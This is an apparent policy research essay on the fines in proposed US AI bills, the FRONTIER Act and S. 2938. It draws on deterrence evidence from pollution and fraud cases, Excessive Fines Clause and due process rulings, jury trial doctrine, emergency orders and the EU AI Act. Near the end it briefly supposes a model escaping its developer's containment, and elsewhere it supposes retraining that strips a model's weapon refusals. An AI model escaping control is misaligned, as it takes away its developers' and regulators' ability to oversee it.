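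One study of environmental violations found that companies' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties, leaving almost no loss attributable to reputation. It covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with a known fine in 148 of them, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent cases, share prices fell by less, and the reputational loss was again statistically insignificant on average.

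If the market adds no penalty of its own, deterrence depends entirely on the legal penalty. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier paper on the same question, found that the size of the penalty was not significantly related to the size of the company, so large companies did not pay unusually small penalties.

Investors respond very differently when a company deceives them. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that companies that had published false accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. Misled investors, customers and suppliers have their own reasons to demand better terms or go elsewhere, whereas a mill's customers lose nothing when it pollutes a river.

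A failure to prevent a catastrophe resembles pollution, since most of the victims would have no dealings with the company. A false safety report falls in between. It could alarm business customers who rely on the model and investors who fear lawsuits. But if they think the statement concerns a remote danger to other people, they may hardly react.

The market reaction to Facebook's 2019 fine seems at first to fit the same pattern. That July, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle FTC charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. When the press reported on July 12 that the FTC had approved the deal, Facebook's shares rose 1.8%, adding roughly $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine.

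But investors had known since April that Facebook expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of the cost. The shares may have risen in July because investors were relieved that the uncertainty was over and that the settlement left the advertising business largely intact. The damage is better judged from March 2018, when news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. Facebook's shares fell by about 7% on the first trading day, a loss of more than $35 billion, but recovered within months.

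A share price is an indirect measure of conduct. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had violated the new order as well. Meta disputed the allegation.

### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The mills' record suggests that an AI regulator might rarely impose fines. Each mill committed a violation about once every five years, and regulators imposed roughly one fine for every 18 violations. At those rates, six large AI developers would together commit about 1.3 violations a year and pay one fine every 14 years. The effect of a mill's fine had more than halved by the second year, so fines would deter little for most of that time.

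A regulator with so few companies to supervise would therefore have to penalize a much larger share of violations. It would have the advantage that every other developer would hear of a fine within hours. But the companies could fight the fines harder. The mills were fined, on average, more than five months after the violation, whereas FERC's case against Barclays took over a decade to produce a payment.

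Some evidence suggests that large companies respond to different pressures than smaller ones. *When and why do plants comply* (2005) covers 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990. Mills owned by larger firms reacted less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If AI developers behave similarly, audits will do little unless penalties follow. The comparison is loose, since even a large paper company of the 1980s was far smaller than Alphabet.

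These studies count violations that happen often enough to analyze, so they don't measure whether fines prevent disasters. That limits what they show about AI, where the worst violation matters far more than the average one. It is reasonable to hope that fewer small violations mean fewer catastrophes, and Johnson offers some support for this, since serious accidents became rarer after the press releases. Shimshack and Ward's paper mill study is less encouraging. It found no significant effect of enforcement on the size of the remaining violations.

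The biggest gap is that Shimshack and Ward left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors, which are close to what the AI bills would mostly penalize. They could study pollution because the mills' own reports were fairly reliable. Employees who falsified the reports risked prison, and reported violations did not rise significantly when an inspector was present.

A mill also had to report a number every month, so a missing report was easy to spot. An AI developer would owe an incident report only after an incident, so if it filed nothing, the government could not tell whether it had no incidents or had failed to report them. If a regulator fined one developer and the others then reported fewer incidents, the drop could mean they had become safer or more secretive. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of internal risks are closer to the mills' monthly reports, because the government would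 at least notice when one was missing.

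## Whether such fines are proportionate and constitutional

A fine can be proportionate to the gravity of the breach, to the harm or gain it caused, or to the offender's means, and a fine that fits one often doesn't fit the others. Courts read the US Constitution as mainly forbidding fines that are far out of proportion to the gravity of the breach. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalties would probably survive that test, because a judge can set them as low as a case requires. Two other provisions are much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. One is the minimum penalty in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The other is the FRONTIER Act's rule that keeps most disputes over an emergency order out of court for up to 45 days, while penalties of $10 million a day may accumulate.

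### Gravity, harm and means

The gravity of an offense depends on how important the rule is and how blameworthy the offender was. Most people would punish a developer that hides a theft of model weights more than one that misreads a deadline, even if both file equally late. Economists mostly set blame aside and compare the fine with the harm or the gain, adjusted for the chance of getting caught. Another approach looks at what the offender can afford, on the view that a fine should hurt a rich company about as much as a poor one.

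Judges sometimes have to choose between basing a penalty on the harm done and basing it on the defendant's wealth. In *United States v. Dish Network* (2020), a trial judge had ordered the satellite television company Dish to pay $280 million for tens of millions of illegal sales calls. The judge had set that amount partly by looking at Dish's profits. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the findings against Dish but told the judge to reconsider the amount, starting from the harm the calls had done rather than the company's wealth.

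The table applies the three approaches to hard cases under the AI bills. The sums saved, spent and earned are assumptions.

| Case | Penalty | Gravity | Harm or gain | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university retrains a downloadable model for $40,000, posts it online and stays out of S. 2938's testing program for 60 days | At least $60 million | Low, if nobody there knew the law applied | No profit; the harm depends on the retraining | 1.2% of a $5 billion endowment |
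| A developer files a FRONTIER Act incident report two days late | Up to $2 million | Low, if the delay was honest | $10,000 in staff time saved | 26 minutes of revenue for OpenAI, eight months for a firm with $3 million a year |
| A developer runs a model for 30 days in defiance of an emergency order that it honestly thinks is wrong | Up to $300 million | Disputed | $600 million in revenue, at $20 million a day | Less than three days of revenue for OpenAI |

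The university has few defenses under the U.S. Senate bill, which counts an open-source release as deployment. It could argue that it didn't modify the model "for use in interstate or foreign commerce," but people in other states can download the modified model. A state university might not be liable, because the bill's penalties apply to a "person" and the U.S. Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal statute does not include a state. A private university with the same laboratory would owe the $60 million, which is 1,500 times what it spent.

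A rich university could pay such a fine, so considering only ability to pay would justify a fine that makes no sense on either of the other two approaches. But if the retraining removed the model's refusals to help with weapons and created a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $10 million. Even then, the minimum is six times too high. Anyone can see a public release, so the chance of detection is close to 100% and the fine doesn't need to be much larger than the expected harm.

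The U.S. House bill may also cover the university, because it adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in later fine-tuning. But a judge could set the penalty for a missing transparency report at $1,000.

Suppose the two-day delay in reporting carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 billion in damage that a prompt warning would have prevented. The expected harm is $100,000, and because the developer reported itself, there is no need to raise the fine to make up for violators who escape detection. A $100,000 fine is therefore proportionate to the expected harm for a company of any size. OpenAI would hardly notice it, while a firm with $3 million in annual revenue would lose about 12 days of revenue. Objecting to that difference means judging the fine by a company's ability to pay rather than by the harm.

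In the emergency case, the approaches lead to opposite conclusions. The $300 million maximum is only half of what the company gained by disobeying. But the company might deserve a small fine if the penalty depends on the gravity of the violation, or none if outside experts agreed with it and the order later turned out to be mistaken. However, an emergency order would be useless if every developer that honestly disagreed with it could ignore it. Courts similarly protect their own injunctions, and can punish someone for criminal contempt for ignoring an injunction even if it was wrong.

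### The Excessive Fines Clause

In 1994 customs inspectors at Los Angeles airport found $357,144 in cash that Hosep Bajakajian and his family were taking abroad. Taking the money out was legal, but the law required travelers to report any amount over $10,000, and Bajakajian pleaded guilty to failing to do so. The trial judge found that the money was lawful and meant to repay a debt, and that Bajakajian had not reported it because growing up in Syria's Armenian minority had made him distrust government. Federal law required him to forfeit all of it, but the judge ordered him to forfeit only $15,000, pay a $5,000 fine and serve probation.

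In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court used the Excessive Fines Clause to block a penalty for the first time. Bajakajian had failed to report that he was taking $357,144 in cash out of the country, and the government sought to keep all of it. The Court ruled 5–4 that this would be "grossly disproportional to the gravity of his offense." He had no connection to the drug dealers and money launderers Congress was targeting, and his offense deprived the government only of information. The sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of at most $5,000.

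Most AI penalties would also punish a company for keeping information from the government. In Bajakajian's case, the government argued that forfeiture served a purpose other than punishment because it deterred smuggling and helped officials learn about crime. The majority replied that deterrence is a traditional goal of punishment. Daily penalties for AI developers are meant largely to deter violations, so courts would very probably treat them as fines under the Excessive Fines Clause.

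An AI developer would then argue that a late report, like Bajakajian's failure to report his cash, deprives the government only of information. But officials who know about stolen weights may be able to prevent an attack, while knowing about Bajakajian's lawful cash would not have prevented any harm. Courts can also take a broad view of harm. In *Jouppi v. State* (2025), Alaska sought to take a pilot's airplane because he had tried to fly a passenger with beer to a village that banned alcohol. State troopers found the beer before the plane took off. The Alaska Supreme Court applied the Bajakajian factors and found that losing the plane was not grossly disproportional to the harm the offense causes. A judge following this reasoning could weigh the danger of unreported AI incidents in general, even if the incident in question did no damage. The ruling binds only Alaska's courts, and the pilot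 asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review it.

Bajakajian's lawyers could also compare the forfeiture with the $5,000 maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines, which was about one-seventieth as large. The FRONTIER Act contains no lower official figure that would make $1 million a day look extreme. Like S. 2938 but unlike the FRONTIER Act, the forfeiture law gave the judge no choice about the amount. A developer could challenge a particular fine under the FRONTIER Act but would have trouble showing that the penalty clause itself is unconstitutional.

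### Open questions about states, wealth and companies

In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause applies to the states. Indiana had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from Tyson Timbs, who had sold a few hundred dollars' worth of heroin, and the Court left it to Indiana's courts to decide whether the seizure was excessive. California, New York and Illinois must therefore respect the same limit when they fine AI developers. Their maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million per violation are unlikely to come near that limit unless a court counts many violations.

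The opinion in *Timbs* traced the Excessive Fines Clause to Magna Carta, which protected an offender's livelihood. That history suggests that an offender's wealth should matter, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether it does, and federal appeals courts disagree. A small developer facing bankruptcy would therefore have a better constitutional argument in some parts of the country than in others.

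The Supreme Court also left open whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), which held that the clause does not cover punitive damages in a dispute between private parties. Lower courts have generally allowed companies to rely on the clause. If the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot, AI developers would have to challenge the fines on due process grounds instead.

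### Penalties that add up

Appeals courts have rarely found an accumulated penalty excessive. The best-known recent case was brought under the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false claims for government payment. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology, a medical practice, submitted 214 Medicare claims that misstated where it had done laboratory tests. The actual damages were $755.54, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Good News and Bad News Regarding Excessive Fines Clause*. The trial judge imposed the legal minimum of $5,500 per claim, $1,177,000 in total, according to Justia's summary of *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology, P.A.* (2021). The Eleventh Circuit upheld the judgment, which was more than 1,500 times the damages.

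The Eleventh Circuit's ruling left some doubt about the reasoning. Arnold & Porter's *The Penalty is Fine* (2022) notes that all three judges joined separate opinions, and Jones Day's *Eleventh Circuit Holds Excessive Fines Clause Applies to Penalties* (2022) called the standard for such cases unsettled. Still, courts had by then accepted that False Claims Act penalties could be unconstitutional but had "uniformly upheld" them, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *The Constitutionality of Statutory Penalties Under the False Claims Act*. In *Grant v. Zorn* (2024), however, the Eighth Circuit found a False Claims Act award excessive.

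Supporters of S. 2938 can cite the Pinellas case, because the bill multiplies a fixed minimum penalty by the number of days, much as the False Claims Act multiplies one by the number of claims. But the False Claims Act penalizes only people who acted knowingly or recklessly or who deliberately ignored the truth, and S. 2938 has no such requirement. The bill's minimum per day is also about 180 times the Act's minimum per claim.

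Whether a daily penalty is excessive depends largely on whether a judge compares the offense with the total fine or with each day's fine. The Colorado Supreme Court considered this question in 2019, in a case involving Dami Hospitality, a motel operator that had gone without workers' compensation insurance for several years. The state had fined it $250 to $500 a day, for a total of $841,200. The court held that the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies, and sent the case back for a comparison of each day's fine with the harm or risk from one day without insurance.

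Under that approach, a fine can't become excessive only because the violation lasted a long time. A developer that published its safety framework 200 days late could be fined $200 million, and the judge would ask only whether $1 million is grossly disproportional to one day without the framework. This helps the government when violations are long, but it would hurt the government in the university's case, because the court would weigh $1 million against a single day of staying out of a testing program.

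In *United States v. Schwarzbaum* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit also went account by account in reviewing the penalties against a man who had failed to report foreign bank accounts properly. It upheld most of the more than $12 million in penalties but struck down $300,000 for one account that had never held more than about $16,000. A developer could similarly get the fine for one trivial violation struck down and still owe most of the total.

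If a minimum fine is unconstitutional, it isn't obvious what the judge should impose instead. In *United States ex rel. Bunk v. Gosselin* (2013), a moving company had sent the government 9,136 tainted invoices, and the minimum penalty came to about $50 million. The trial judge considered that excessive, concluded that the court could not award less, and awarded nothing. The Fourth Circuit reversed, allowed the whistleblower who had brought the case to seek $24 million, and upheld that amount. Under S. 2938, government lawyers could similarly offer to accept less than the minimum from a university. The fine would then depend on the prosecutor's leniency, which is worse than leaving it to a judge's discretion.

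### Due process

Companies can also challenge a penalty under the Constitution's due process guarantees. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railroad had overcharged two sisters by 66 cents each, and an Arkansas court awarded each of them $75 under a state law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the awards, though each was about 114 times the overcharge. It held that a penalty violates due process only when it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable." The legislature did not have to match the penalty to the passengers' loss, and could consider how many chances a railroad had to overcharge people and the public's interest in enforcing the official fares.

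This reasoning fits the AI bills, since a fine for one late report is also meant to make other developers report on time. But the Williams case involved two payments of $75, and later courts have been more concerned about total amounts. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made 1,850,440 illegal automated calls. At the legal minimum of $500 per call, the company owed $925 million. The Ninth Circuit held that the total can violate due process even when each $500 award is acceptable, and told the trial court to reconsider.

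A developer that owed hundreds of millions of dollars for a late document would cite *ViSalus*. The government would answer that the $925 million in that case was damages awarded to private plaintiffs, whose losses were far smaller. The constitutional question may seldom arise under the FRONTIER Act, because a judge who thinks a total is oppressive can impose a smaller penalty without deciding whether the full amount is constitutional.

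### Jury trials and fines by agencies

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil lawsuit that common-law courts heard when the country was founded. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling put more than 200 statutes in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service analysis *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

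In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could assess fines without a jury because its orders did not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC had concluded that phone companies failed to protect their customers' location data, and assessed about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. Both paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the whole case to a jury. In the meantime, the company owes no interest or late fee, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, could collect its penalties from people's wages and tax refunds.

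The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by sending every civil penalty to court from the start. Under the *AT&T* ruling, its sponsors could still have the Commerce Department first propose a nonbinding penalty and explain its calculation, much as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission did with Barclays. Other developers would learn how the department judges violations, and any company that disputed the penalty would keep its right to a jury.

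Such a system might collect money slowly. Whitehurst (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies* that Mark Chenoweth, president of the libertarian-leaning New Civil Liberties Alliance, expects companies to become more willing to challenge agency orders before paying. The Congressional Research Service also thinks this is possible, and adds that the Justice Department, which has its own priorities and a limited staff, would gain more control over which cases go ahead.

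### Emergency orders and the right to challenge them

An FCC fine costs nothing extra while a company waits for its day in court. The FRONTIER Act treats emergency orders very differently. The Secretary of Commerce can begin with a provisional order, on a preliminary finding, and section 8 sets this timetable:

- The order takes effect when the Secretary serves it.
- The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses.
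- The Secretary has to decide within 30 days of the application.
- The order ends after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.

No court may review or pause the provisional order until there is a final order. A developer that defied it for 30 days could owe $300 million before any judge could consider whether the Secretary had the facts about its model right. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution, which a developer could bring at once.

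Under the bill, a developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but must comply while the case is pending. Courts often pause an order when the challenger seems likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. The bill, however, lets the judge pause a final order only after determining that it is unlawful, which leaves little room for quick relief.

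The classic objection to such fines comes from *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut railroad rates and threatened anyone who charged more with heavy fines and, in some cases, up to five years in prison. A railroad could challenge the rates in court only by breaking the law and exposing its employees to these penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to frighten a company out of going to court are unconstitutional, whether or not the rates were fair.

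In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Court was less sympathetic to a mining company that wanted to sue before the government enforced a rule about union representatives. The company faced penalties of up to $5,000 a day if it disobeyed. The Court did not let it sue early because no penalty would become payable until a commission and an appeals court had reviewed it, and obeying in the meantime would not have seriously harmed the company.

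A developer that obeyed an emergency order to suspend a model earning $20 million a day would lose $900 million in 45 days, and the FRONTIER Act offers no compensation if the order was a mistake. In this respect the bill is closer to *Young* than to *Thunder Basin*.

*Sackett v. EPA* (2012) offers developers only limited help against the FRONTIER Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore wetlands on their building lot and argued that they could not sue until it took them to court. By the government's reading, they risked penalties of up to $75,000 a day while they waited. All nine justices let the couple sue because the Clean Water Act did not rule out early review. The FRONTIER Act does, and the justices did not decide whether the Constitution requires such review.

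A closer precedent is *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), decided by the D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act. The court upheld a law that lets the Environmental Protection Agency order companies to clean up toxic waste and prevents them from challenging the orders in court until the agency enforces them. Companies that disobeyed faced penalties of up to $37,500 a day. The judges saw no *Young* problem because a company could refuse to comply and wait, and would pay only if a court found that it had willfully disobeyed a proper order "without sufficient cause." The FRONTIER Act provides no such defense to its civil penalty, and it bars a company from disputing a final order's validity in the penalty lawsuit.

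The sponsors can reasonably reply that the Secretary may need to act quickly. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The Secretary must also share the evidence at the hearing and show that it is adequate, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed officials to close dangerous mines immediately and hold the hearing later. A model that might help someone release a pathogen is at least as good a reason to act before a hearing.

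The mining law, however, required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, compared with 30 days for a decision under the FRONTIER Act. A court would probably still accept a delay of 30 to 45 days in a real emergency, as long as a judge eventually reviews the order.

If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the bill provides no point at which a court could review the provisional order on ordinary grounds. The Attorney General could still sue for up to $450 million for the days on which the developer disobeyed it. The developer could try to dispute the order's validity in that case by arguing that the bill's ban on such challenges mentions only final orders. But another clause allows review of a provisional order only after a final one exists, and only in a separate case.

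Penalties based on an order that no judge may examine are the part of the bill most likely to fail under *Young*. Congress could fix this by letting the developer dispute a lapsed order in the penalty case and by adding the "sufficient cause" defense. The developer in the third hard case would then owe nothing if it had good grounds for refusing to comply, but a developer that refused only because it expected to profit would still owe the penalty.

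### Objections to harsh fines

Companies have objected to penalties imposed before any harm occurs. In a July 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Anthropic asked the state to rely mainly on holding developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, and to narrow enforcement before harm. It accepted such enforcement when a company failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about the plan, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's penalties fall mostly within those exceptions, and the main additions concern incident reports, audits and outside verification.

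Sponsors answer complaints about small firms by pointing to the bill's size thresholds. In a statement when the bill came out, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office praised it for sparing "smaller innovators" from red tape, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that it focuses on a handful of companies. The framework, audit and verification duties do focus on a handful of companies, but the transparency and incident reporting duties apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, with the same $1 million maximum penalty.

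Another objection is that high fines discourage companies from reporting incidents honestly. Suppose a security engineer finds odd log entries on a Friday. If a report filed the following Wednesday could bring a fine of $1 million or more, the company's lawyers may tell the engineer to write as little as possible and may read the definition of an incident narrowly. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the confidential reports and could sue over them. Congress took the opposite approach in a 2022 law on cyberattack reports, which bars governments from basing an enforcement action solely on what a company reported.

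Defenders of the fines can reply that the 72-hour period runs regardless of what the lawyers write down, and that the maximum fine grows while a company stays silent. This works only if the government can find out another way. A rule like the one in the 2022 law, limited to companies that reported on time or nearly on time, would remove much of the fear without excusing concealment.

The objection that regulation would harm open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is stronger against S. 2938 than against the FRONTIER Act. During the debate over SB 1047, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that punishing developers for what others did with their models would stifle open-source work and hurt universities. S. 2938 would have a similar effect for a different reason. It regulates the people who modify a model, and many of them would stop working with the largest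 open models rather than hire a lawyer.

Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights can require a new transparency report, which is a modest burden. An emergency order is more troublesome because it also covers modified versions of the model, and anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The developer could take down its own copy but could not recall the others, so the Secretary would have to word the order carefully to avoid fining the developer for failing to recall them.

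Safety groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have worried more about gaps in the bills than about their harshness. They can point out that the release of an open model is irreversible, which is a sound argument for a strict duty to test but does not justify charging a university the same minimum fine as Google.

The fairness of the fines would matter more if the FRONTIER Act imposed more substantive duties. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If a new clause fined a developer whenever a model escaped, even a careful company could owe $1 million a day for an accident. A duty to take reasonable precautions would avoid that.

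### The European standard

The EU's AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive." Because fines must be dissuasive, a token fine for a rich company could break EU law, while nothing in the US Constitution stops Congress or a judge from setting a fine too low. The Act's general rules on penalties also require governments to consider whether small companies and start-ups can survive the fine, so a company's ability to pay matters from the start.

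EU courts also review fines more strictly than American courts do. An American court applying the Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause looks for gross disproportion and defers to the legislature. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the European Commission imposes on a model developer. A developer with a reasonable complaint that a fine is too high but not grossly disproportionate therefore has a better chance before the Court of Justice than under the Eighth Amendment.

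In *Maksimovic* (2019), the European Court of Justice ruled on Austrian fines that closely resemble those in S. 2938. Austria fined employers who lacked wage records or permits for workers posted from other countries. The law set a minimum fine for each worker, added the fines together and put no limit on the total, and managers involved in repairs at one factory faced fines of millions of euros. The court accepted that Austria could punish missing paperwork and could fine employers more when more workers were affected. But it held that the law went beyond what was necessary to enforce the rules, because a high minimum multiplied without limit, together with other features such as the threat of prison for nonpayment, left too little room to fit the fine to the offense. S. 2938 also has a high minimum and no limit on the total. The FRONTIER Act has no limit either, but it would let judges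 reduce the fine for a late document to almost nothing.
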